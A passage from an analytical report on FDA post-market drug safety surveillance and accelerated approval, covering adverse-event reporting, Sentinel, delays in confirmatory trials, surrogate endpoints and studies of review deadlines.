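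In the study of accelerated approvals, six drugs received new boxed warnings, four were the subject of safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons. These add up to at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. That upper limit matches the share in the 2026 study of all new medicines, though some of the cancer drugs had been on sale for less than five years. Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so they could not measure how much of the risk comes from the accelerated pathway.

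The targeted cancer drugs are more informative about how long new risks keep appearing. Their labels carried an average of 5.1 warnings and precautions at approval and 8.5 ten years later. Of the 37 drugs, 30 gained at least one warning or precaution five or more years after approval, and nine gained one after more than ten years. New warnings became less frequent over time, and the gravest risks mostly emerged early, with only two drugs gaining a boxed warning after the fifth year. Four drugs ended up with fewer boxed warnings than they had at approval.

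### Is a third too many?

Joseph Ross, the senior researcher on the 2017 study, told KFF Health News that faster approvals and lighter regulation "have consequences". Caleb Alexander, a drug safety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who was not involved in the study, drew a different lesson from it, that surveillance is important because people learn a great deal about a medicine only once many patients use it. He also asked what the right number of late discoveries would be.

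The number of safety actions doesn't show how much trials miss, because it also rises when monitoring catches more. It would help to know whether the company or the FDA had any sign of each late-discovered harm at approval. Japanese records offer some evidence, because companies there keep a risk management plan for each medicine that lists its known risks, its suspected risks and important gaps in knowledge. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (2025) followed 38 of these plans for eight years after approval. Companies added 43 known risks, of which 14 had been listed as suspected risks and 29, about two-thirds, had not. A stricter reading of the same trial data would probably not have revealed those 29, but larger or longer trials might have.

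In the same plans, surveillance settled few of the risks that companies suspected at approval. Eight years later, 14 of the 119 had been confirmed, none had been ruled out, and 105 were still only suspected. Medicines approved for new uses during those eight years acquired an average of 2.73 new safety concerns, compared with 0.48 for the rest.

*Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that medicines tested on fewer people generally did not have more trouble later, which suggests that small trials are not the main problem. However, companies often test a medicine on few people because few have the disease, and a harm is harder to notice when few people take the drug. In the 2026 study, medicines for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to have their first safety action.

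Studying a drug's safety more closely after approval does seem to uncover more problems. Of the cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 13 had required follow-up studies that included safety analyses. Twelve of those 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Doernberg and colleagues also found that action came earlier for medicines if the FDA had ordered a safety study at approval. But the FDA orders such studies when it already has a concern, so these medicines may also have been riskier.

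The most useful missing figure is the number of people injured before the FDA acted. Suppose a drug seriously harms one user in 2,000 and 400,000 people start taking it each year. It will have harmed 200 people if the FDA acts after one year, and 840 if the FDA acts after 4.2 years, the median in the 2017 study. A cohort study would count either case as one drug with one safety event.

### From a patient to a safety signal

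Many of these discoveries begin with individual reports. Suppose a woman taking a new blood-pressure tablet develops liver failure, and her doctor phones the manufacturer. A call-centre worker records the details, which must include an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event for the report to be valid. Staff then check whether the event is serious and whether it is listed on the drug's label. Liver failure is serious and, in this case, is not listed, so the company has 15 days to report it to the FDA.

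For many years, such reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 the agency launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which combines reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and other products in one dashboard, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the new system changes how the FDA publishes and analyses reports, but not what companies have to submit.

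FDA staff look in the database for safety signals, which are hints that a drug may be causing a harm. One common tool is the reporting odds ratio. It compares how often a given event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs. Suppose the database holds a million reports, 2,000 of them about the tablet:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events |
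|---|---|---|
| The tablet | 40 | 1,960 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 993,000 |

For the tablet, the odds that a report concerns liver failure are 40/1,960, or about 0.020. For all other drugs they are 5,000/993,000, or about 0.005. The reporting odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

(40 × 993,000) / (1,960 × 5,000) = 4.05

To allow for chance, analysts calculate a confidence interval. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/40 + 1/1,960 + 1/5,000 + 1/993,000), or about 0.16, which gives a 95% interval from 2.96 to 5.55. Analysts commonly treat a ratio as a signal if the whole interval lies above 1 and there are at least three reports, and the tablet easily meets both criteria.

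The ratio can mislead in both directions. If a newspaper story about the tablet prompts doctors to report three times as many of its liver failures, the ratio rises to about 12, although the drug is no more dangerous. If instead the tablet often causes nausea and patients send in 6,000 additional reports about that, liver failure makes up a much smaller share of the tablet's reports, the ratio falls to 1.0 and the signal disappears. The review *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (2026) identifies duplicate reports and the effects of patients' other medicines as further problems, and cautions that a high ratio does not prove that the drug caused the event.

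### The missing denominator

To turn the tablet's 40 reports into a risk, the FDA would need to know how many people took the drug and what share of cases doctors and patients reported. If they reported 6% of cases and one million people took the drug, the 40 reports represent about 670 cases, a risk of about 1 in 1,500. If they reported half of the cases and ten million people took it, the risk is 1 in 125,000. Reporting systems proposed for AI would have the same gap unless developers also disclosed how much people use each model.

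A reporting rate of 6% is realistic. A systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, summarised in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The rate can be no higher for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes off in sheets. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. Reporting rates were much higher in other groups, at 47.5% among 80 patients with severe allergic reactions and 71.6% among 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian centre. Because the rates vary so much, no single correction factor can be used to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports.

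Under-reporting has less effect on the reporting odds ratio. If doctors report only 6% of every kind of event, all four numbers in the table shrink in proportion and the ratio stays the same. The ratio becomes unreliable when doctors report some events or drugs more readily than others. Doctors seldom blame a drug for a common illness such as a heart attack, which is one reason the heart risks of the painkiller rofecoxib were hard to see in individual reports.

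Despite these weaknesses, the FDA acts on most of the signals it publishes. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) examined 603 potential signals that the agency published from the database between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 of them and had acted on 78% of those, nearly always by changing the label.

The quality of the evidence for these actions is less clear. Among the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, the researchers found relevant published research on 57, but at least one study confirmed the FDA's action for only 17. They did not accept case reports as confirmation. Schneider (2022) explained in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* that a rare harm may never get a better study than a case report, and that the FDA can see unpublished trial data and the full text of reports.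 So the low figure may reflect secrecy as much as weak evidence. The 78% also does not measure the system's accuracy, since it covers only signals that the FDA noticed and thought worth publishing.

### Reports that companies do not pass on

The system also depends on companies forwarding the reports they receive. On 5 March 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to the US arm of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of semaglutide (sold as Ozempic for diabetes). The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026) followed an inspection in early 2025 and described several ways serious reports had failed to reach the agency.

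The company's written procedures let staff reject a report if the person making it thought the drug had not caused the harm. One customer had a disabling stroke while taking liraglutide, another of the company's drugs, but said the two were unrelated, and staff rejected the report. US rules require companies to report such events whether or not anyone considers them drug-related, which is sensible because one patient cannot tell what caused a stroke.

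Staff also rejected a report of a man's death on semaglutide for not identifying the patient, but FDA inspectors found the identifying details in the company's files. A report of suicidal thoughts waited for medical review and reached the FDA 58 days after the company received it. A doctor told a company representative that a depressed patient on semaglutide had died by suicide, and the company had not submitted that case when the FDA sent its warning letter. Some reports were more than 800 days late, according to BioSpace's *Novo hit with FDA warning letter for unreported Ozempic safety signals*.

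None of this shows that semaglutide caused the deaths, and the FDA did not say whether it had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026). The letter describes faulty procedures and poor supervision of contractors, and does not allege deliberate concealment. But the timing was unfortunate, because the FDA had begun investigating in 2023 whether semaglutide's class of drugs was linked to self-harm, and reports of suicide and suicidal thoughts are part of the evidence on that question.

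Novo Nordisk had found part of the problem itself. In April 2024 it discovered that staff were wrongly rejecting cases because its procedures complied with foreign rules but not with American ones. It closed the matter that December without correcting the definition in the current procedure or confirming that it had submitted all the missing cases. The FDA concluded that the violations "suggest systemic failures" and said it was concerned about the company's whole product range. Novo Nordisk (2026) responded that patient safety was a top priority and that it had taken, and would keep taking, measures to address the FDA's observations. The FDA found the violations by visiting the company and reading its files. It could not have found them in the FDA's database, because rejected reports are missing from it, just as if those patients had never had a problem.

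### Searching insurance records

The 2007 law required the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, that did not rely on people submitting reports. Sentinel mainly uses insurance claims, which show who received a drug and who later needed treatment. The FDA can therefore count a drug's users and compare them with similar patients who took something else. Insurers keep their own records and run the same program, sent by the Sentinel team, on their data. They return only summary results, which the team combines. By April 2024, the system covered 128.7 million people then enrolled in a health plan, along with older records on many more.

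*An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the FDA uses the system. The Sentinel Operations Center, which runs the system, prepared the report with the agency. The FDA advanced 86 studies in those three years. They contributed to four label changes, one product withdrawal and five reviews of applications from companies. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded that a safety concern needed no action for the time being.

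One of the label changes drew on both individual reports and Sentinel. FDA staff read a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a heart medicine of the type called beta-blockers. A single case could not show how many children were at risk, so the agency used Sentinel to find out how often doctors gave children these drugs and how often low blood sugar followed. It combined the results with adverse-event reports and poison-centre data, then added a warning to the labels of all beta-blockers.

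Sentinel has also helped the FDA to relax restrictions. A national programme required patients taking clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, to have regular blood tests because the drug can destroy white blood cells. A review of the programme drew on Sentinel data about how patients used the drug, how well they kept to the tests and how often their white cell counts fell. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025.

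The system has been less successful at finding harms nobody suspected. Since 2022, the FDA has used software to scan users' records for any condition that appears unusually often after they start a drug. It tested the method on three medicines and then applied it to other widely used ones. Alerts from two scans led to formal inquiries, and the FDA closed both at the first stage. Many of the other alerts were for known side effects or signs of the patients' existing illnesses. The alerts for semaglutide included obesity and sleep apnoea, which are common among the people who take it, and those for the migraine drug erenumab included headache.

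The FDA often cannot use Sentinel to investigate a safety concern. From 2022 to 2024, when the agency considered ordering safety studies, it judged the system insufficient for 134 safety concerns. By the end of 2024, it had found the system sufficient for only 26 serious risks, involving 11 drugs. Insurance claims show that a patient had a test or a diagnosis, but often leave out the test result, the severity of the illness and other details that a doctor would record. The Sentinel team is now linking claims to medical records to fill this gap, but it has those records for far fewer patients.

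There is little independent evidence on Sentinel's value. When Dhodapkar and colleagues checked the signals from 2014 and 2015, they found relevant Sentinel assessments for only four, and none supported the action the FDA had taken. Four cases are too few to judge the system by, and it has grown since. Going by the organisation's own figures, Sentinel seems most useful for checking a specific suspicion that arose elsewhere.

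A comparison group is still an advantage. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* (2026) reviewed 24 studies that Korea required companies to carry out after drugs were approved. Most reported no significant new safety information, but none had a comparison group, so they could not have shown that a drug made a common illness more common.

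### What cohort and database studies can measure

The cohort studies count a harm only after someone detects it, and detection depends heavily on how many people take the drug. Suppose two drugs each cause the same serious reaction in one user in 5,000. If two million people take the first drug and 5,000 people with a rare disease take the second, the first will cause about 400 reactions and the second about one. If doctors report 6% of them, the FDA will receive about 24 reports on the first drug and probably none on the second. A cohort study would record a safety event for the first drug and none for the second, although they are equally dangerous.

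This also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of medicines with a safety action in their first five years may have fallen after 2008 because newer medicines were safer, because more of them were for rare diseases, or because reviewers put more warnings on the label from the start. The cohorts do show that for at least a quarter to a third of new medicines, doctors and patients spent years unaware of a risk that the FDA later considered important enough for a boxed warning, a public notice or a withdrawal.

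Insurance databases can estimate how common a harm is, but their comparisons are reliable only when the groups of patients are similar. A drug that made heart attacks slightly more common would stand out clearly among millions of records, and so would a harmless drug whose users were a few years older than the comparison group. Researchers can adjust for age, but claims data often lack information on smoking, weight and how ill a patient was when treatment began. A large randomised trial remains the more reliable test for such a small increase.

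Neither kind of study can show how many injuries a slower or stricter review would have prevented, or how many patients would have suffered while they waited. Drugs that the FDA approves quickly differ from those it approves slowly in the diseases they treat and the strength of their evidence. To separate the effect of the review from the effect of the drug, researchers need cases where the speed of review changed for reasons unrelated to the drug.

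## Whether confirmatory trials are finished on time and show benefit

Adverse-event reports and insurance records mainly help the FDA find harms. The agency depends on the company's confirmatory trial to learn whether a medicine with accelerated approval helps patients. Auditors and academics have counted how many of these trials finish on time and how many show a benefit. Most count indications, or approved uses, because one drug may have accelerated approval for several diseases. A drug that loses one indication may stay on sale for others. Converting an indication means giving it traditional approval.

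### How many trials are late

The main official count comes from *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), by the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It covers all 278 applications that the FDA's main drug centre granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Completed trials had taken four years on average, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*.

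Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues at Harvard Medical School found that a higher share of trials were late. They identified 177 required trials for 140 indications approved between January 2012 and July 2021, according to HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline*. Of the 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late, including 39 of the 84 cancer trials and 15 of the 16 others. Companies had completed 27 of the late trials, a median of one year after the deadline, and 24 were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

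HHS OIG's 34% and Deshmukh's 54% are compatible because they use different calculations. HHS OIG divided the 35 late applications by all applications with unfinished trials, many of them recent and not yet due, and did not count trials that finished late. Deshmukh's group counted trials that finished late and left out unfinished ones that were not yet due, so its figure is closer to the chance that a company will miss its deadline. Dividing the 35 late applications by all 278 approvals would give only 13%.

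The FDA can also be lenient about the deadlines. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) identified 33 studies that companies expected to finish a year or more after the FDA's due date. Gregg Gonsalves, a Yale professor who campaigned in the 1980s for faster approval of AIDS drugs, told NPR that the bargain behind accelerated approval was "broken in a way that needs serious repair".

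### What the finished trials show

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced all 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By the end of August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval after a median of 3.1 years. Another 30 had been withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 were undecided.

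The 102 converted indications had entered the market on limited evidence. Their trials had a median of 143 patients, and 70 of the 102 had no comparison group. By the rule of three, a trial with no cases of a given harm among 143 treated patients cannot rule out a rate of about 2%.

The confirmatory trials were more informative. In 34 of the 102, the drug lengthened overall survival. Only 35 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement. The researchers also scored the trials on a European scale that combines effectiveness, side effects and quality of life. Of the 98 trials they could score, 46 showed high benefit, 29 intermediate and 23 low. The FDA had converted all of these indications to regular approval, including the 23 with low benefit.

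Ian Liu and colleagues, also at Harvard, studied how often accelerated approval leads to a benefit that patients would notice (Hayes 2024, *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits*). They examined 46 cancer indications approved from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still undecided after a median of 6.3 years. Of the 29 converted indications, seven had shown gains in both survival and quality of life, seven in survival only, six in quality of life only, and nine in neither. So only 20 of the 46 indications (43%) had a proven benefit in survival or quality of life.

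The nine drugs that showed neither gain may still work. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group can switch to the new drug once their disease worsens, which narrows the difference in survival. Some trials are also too small to detect a modest gain. Both reasons appear in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for an institute that assesses the value of medicines.

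### Confirming one surrogate with another

Companies often "confirm" a benefit with a second surrogate endpoint. Liu's group examined the evidence behind 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval, all for cancer indications approved since 2013. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 19 relied on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Seven relied on tumour response, all of them among the 19 conversions from 2021 to 2023. In the remaining case, the FDA converted the approval even though the trial was negative.

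If a drug was approved because tumour shrinkage was "reasonably likely" to predict longer life, a second trial that finds more shrinkage shows that the shrinkage is real, but not that patients live longer. In CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*, Reshma Ramachandran of Yale said that as many as 40% of cancer drugs use the same surrogate for both approval and confirmation. She also cited an analysis of cancer trials in which only one of 15 surrogates correlated strongly with overall survival.

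A surrogate also tends to leave out harm. A drug can slow a tumour and still fail to extend life because its side effects kill some patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give the example of bevacizumab (Avastin), which received accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008 because it appeared to delay progression. Four confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit, and treatment-related deaths help explain why patients did not live longer.

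Even a trial that measures survival may not confirm the drug's benefit in its original use if it enrols different patients. In Liu's sample, 62% of conversions were for a different indication from the first, most often an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer. Patients at an earlier stage can be easier to recruit, but a good result in them does not prove that the drug helps the sicker patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

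The problem extends beyond cancer. Liu's group also examined 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024 (Craven 2025, *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints*). Many of the confirmatory trials and conversions to full approval still relied on surrogate endpoints, according to AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals*.

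### Why trials run late

Other required studies also have difficulty recruiting patients who can already get the drug on prescription. The FDA approved avacopan (Tavneos), a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 and ordered a further safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was meant to measure.

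Companies also have a financial reason to delay, and it is strongest when they expect the trial to fail. The pattern that Tibau and colleagues found fits this explanation. These are the median times to conversion for the 102 successful cancer indications, depending on what was known at accelerated approval:

| At accelerated approval | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial already under way | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
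| Priority review, for drugs that may bring a major improvement | 2.9 years | 5.1 years |
| Boxed warning on the label | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Low benefit in the first trial | 3.8 years | 2.4 years |

Drugs that turned out to lengthen survival converted to regular approval after about 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning sign.

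Statistics could produce much of the same pattern without any foot-dragging, because large effects take less time to detect. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that multiplies the death rate by h, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly this many deaths:

deaths needed = 42 / (ln h)²

If the drug cuts the death rate by 40%, h is 0.6 and the trial needs about 160 deaths. If it cuts the rate by 20%, the trial needs about 840, so researchers must recruit many more patients or wait much longer. Tibau and colleagues compared one factor at a time without adjusting for the others, so we can't tell from their figures whether a trial was late because the company was slow or because the drug had a small effect.

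Weak enforcement is easier to document. The FDA's main sanction is withdrawing the approval, which is unattractive when patients have no other treatment and the evidence is incomplete rather than negative. The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) calls the confirmatory trial the FDA's "primary guardrail" and describes it as "limited in execution".

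For that review, HHS OIG read the FDA's internal files on 24 drugs. It chose ten because people it interviewed had raised concerns about them, and picked the other 14 at random from the remaining 268. HHS OIG had concerns about three: aducanumab (Aduhelm) for Alzheimer's disease, hydroxyprogesterone (Makena) for preventing preterm birth, and eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The FDA's own reviewers or outside advisers had objected to all three at some stage. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, the agency had also considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. The proportion of three in 24 can't be applied to the whole pathway, because HHS OIG deliberately included contentious drugs. HHS OIG also did not judge whether the FDA's decisions were right.

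Eteplirsen shows how approving a drug on weak evidence can affect later decisions. Its surrogate was the level of dystrophin, a protein that patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, key FDA staff thought that a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level, but in the trials it stayed below 1%. The review team recommended against approval, but the director of the FDA's drug centre overruled them in 2016, arguing in part that the company, Sarepta, would otherwise run out of money for research on such drugs. The confirmatory trial was due to finish in 2021 and was still delayed when HHS OIG reported in 2025.

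Between 2019 and 2021, the FDA approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate endpoint. HHS OIG found that the clinical reviewer for one of them doubted that the evidence met the legal standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. In November 2025, Sarepta published confirmatory trial results for two of its drugs of this type. After 96 weeks, patients on the drugs were not significantly better at climbing stairs than those on a placebo. The company still plans to seek traditional approval.

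HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials that Congress created in 2022. The FDA disagreed, and HHS OIG's page for the report lists the recommendation as closed unimplemented on 18 May 2026. The FDA did carry out a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

### Faster withdrawals and the 2022 reform

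The case for starting confirmatory trials early rests largely on the FDA's own cancer data. Leaders of its cancer centre reported in 2022 that failed indications left the market after a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at approval and 7.3 years if it was not, according to CenterWatch. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that successful drugs also converted to full approval sooner, after an average of 3 years compared with 4.9.

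Requiring every trial to start early would probably achieve less than these gaps suggest. Companies may choose to start early with the drugs they trust most. Also, a trial that starts a year before approval finishes a year sooner after approval than an equally long trial that starts at approval. If approval has to wait for the trial to begin, patients lose some of that time.

The FDA's cancer leaders proposed avoiding much of the wait by having a company run one randomised trial both to support accelerated approval and to confirm benefit. The FDA could grant accelerated approval after an interim analysis of tumour response, and the same patients would stay in the trial until researchers could compare survival. Julie Gralow, chief medical officer of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, objected that companies would want some sign of success from a small trial before paying for a large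 one.

Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, found that the median time for cancer drugs to convert to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, while the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because recently approved drugs can enter such a calculation only if they convert or are withdrawn quickly. For example, a drug approved in 2022 that converted in 2024 is counted as taking two years, but one that will take six years is not yet counted.

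Liu's group also found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. These trends are based on ten withdrawals and 29 conversions. Both studies therefore found that failed cancer drugs now leave the market sooner, but they did not both find that successful ones are confirmed sooner.

The 2022 reform cannot explain most of this improvement. Half of the withdrawals that HHS OIG counted had occurred since January 2021, nearly two years before Congress passed the law. The FDA had already begun to review old cancer approvals and ask companies to withdraw those whose confirmatory trials had failed, and most companies agreed.

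Companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that withdrawal took 11 months for bevacizumab and 30 months for Makena under the old procedure, and seven months for the blood cancer drug Pepaxto under the new one. The new procedure looks faster, but there is only one case under it to compare.

The backlog may also have shrunk. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano, 2026) found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026, whereas HHS OIG had found 35 applications with overdue trials in May 2022. Only seven of the 24 requirements were more than a year late, and the median delay was under five months. The two counts are not strictly comparable. HHS OIG counted applications at one FDA centre and used the trial's planned completion date, whereas Dardouri and DiStefano counted individual requirements and used the final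 report's due date. The backlog also shrinks when a company withdraws a drug whose trial is overdue.

It is too early to say whether the law has shortened delays. If confirmation takes about three years, most drugs approved since the start of 2023 are only now reaching the three-year mark. The FDA also makes exceptions. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known patients in the United States, before the confirmatory trial had started enrolling. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling the faster-review voucher it would receive from the FDA on approval.

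The yearly renewals of Europe's conditional authorisations put more pressure on companies. The liver drug obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) went through both systems. In 2024 its confirmatory trials failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, although a comparison with the records of untreated patients was more favourable. The European Commission revoked the conditional authorisation that year. The FDA refused to convert the American approval to full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the company to withdraw the drug. One drug is not enough to show which system works better in general, and the two systems do not cover the same set of medicines.

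### What early access has gained

Accelerated approval has brought some very good drugs to patients years sooner. Early successes included antiretroviral drugs for HIV and imatinib for a form of leukaemia. Merck credits the pathway with making its cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) available about three years earlier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The gains are probably uneven, because many of the drugs have not been shown to lengthen life.

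Defenders of the pathway regard withdrawals as evidence that it works. Most of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed accepted that some drugs would fail, and many cited bevacizumab as a case in which the FDA tested an early promise and acted on the result. Doctors may also respond to a failed trial before the agency does. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on drugs that lost one indication but stayed on the market for others, whose use fell after the negative trial result.

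Wonsettler (2024), in *Cancer Drugs Speed to Accelerated Approvals, Then Hit the Brakes*, cites an estimate that Medicare spent at least $569 million from 2017 to 2019 on cancer drugs for ten indications in which confirmatory trials had shown that the drugs did not lengthen survival. Wonsettler works for a company that helps insurers manage cancer treatment, so she has a professional interest in limiting such spending.

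### Why the percentages differ

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, from an advocacy group that supports the pathway, covers all diseases. It counts 344 approvals up to the end of 2024. Its conversion rate is lower than those in the cancer studies, mainly because more of its cases are undecided:

| Count | Indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
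| Tibau and colleagues | 166 for cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 for all diseases, 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |

Of the 110 undecided approvals in the largest count, 87 were less than about five years old. Leaving out the undecided approvals raises the conversion rate to 81%, but it also removes the slowest trials, which may be the least likely to succeed.

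The definition of benefit matters even more. Among Liu's 46 indications, the FDA converted 74% of the settled cases to regular approval, but only 43% of all cases had a proven gain in survival or quality of life, 30% had a proven gain in survival, and 15% had both. The FDA's own cancer reviewers found that benefit had been verified for 55% of 93 indications approved up to May 2017, but the agency accepts delayed progression or a lasting tumour response as verification, and Liu's group did not.

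Some requirements to confirm a drug's effectiveness end without a result. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* covers 52 accelerated approvals of drugs that the FDA had singled out as especially promising. By January 2024, companies had fulfilled half of these requirements. The FDA had released them from six others because the study was no longer feasible or would no longer be useful, and a count of late trials would leave those six out.

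### What the audits can say about approving early

Audits can measure how long companies take to finish trials and what the FDA does with the results, but not whether patients as a group gained from early approval, because audits count indications rather than people. Dardouri and DiStefano estimated that about 330 Americans were eligible for one drug with an overdue trial and about 35,000 for another, yet each counts once in the total. A low withdrawal rate could mean that the FDA chooses promising drugs, that it demands too much evidence before approval, or that it fails to remove drugs that do not work.

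The audits supply some of the numbers needed to model early approval. In the earlier ten-year example, a good drug did 100 units of good a year, a bad one did 150 units of harm a year, and the alternative to early approval was to wait two years for a trial. Suppose that 80% of drugs are good, close to the 81% of settled cases that the FDA converted. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 8 × 100 = 640. If bad drugs stay on sale for T years, approving early is worth 0.8 × 10 × 100 − 0.2 × T × 150 = 800 − 30T, which is better than waiting if T is below 5.3 years. Early approval is therefore better if withdrawal takes 3.8 years, as it did when a trial was already running, but worse if it takes 7.3 years, as it did when none had started.

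About half of Liu's settled cases showed a proven gain in survival or quality of life. If only half of the drugs are good, the limit falls to 1.3 years, and waiting would be better even with a trial under way. This calculation overstates the harm because it treats every drug without a proven benefit as harmful, and both versions use invented amounts of good and harm. But it shows that the case for early approval depends as much on what the FDA accepts as proof of benefit as on how quickly companies finish their trials.

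## What faster and slower review did to safety and access

How early a regulator should approve drugs also depends on how many mistakes a shorter review causes. To estimate this number, researchers have looked for natural experiments, in which something other than the drug changed the speed of its review.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA accepted target dates for its drug reviews under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for drugs with priority review. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires the FDA to meet its targets, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and by 2008 they paid for about half of the agency's new drug reviews.

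The date of a deadline depends on when the company applied, not on how dangerous the drug is. In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to receive a boxed warning or leave the market for safety reasons. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

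| Share with a later safety problem | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected data | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed many of them too. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo.

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100, but the result depends on very few drugs. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been 11% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

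Reviewers may also approve the easy cases early, which would leave the harder ones for the last weeks. If that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems as those approved just before it, but in the original study they had fewer.

In 2012 Carpenter and three colleagues published a larger analysis that again linked deadlines to safety problems. The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had corrected errors in the data and allowed for other differences between the drugs. In 2017 the three economists, with Miller and another colleague, examined 219 drugs in an internal FDA database (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*). By July 2016, 30 of the drugs had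 received new boxed warnings and 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons. Neither the timing of the review nor the size of the trials predicted which drugs would be affected. With so few affected drugs, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

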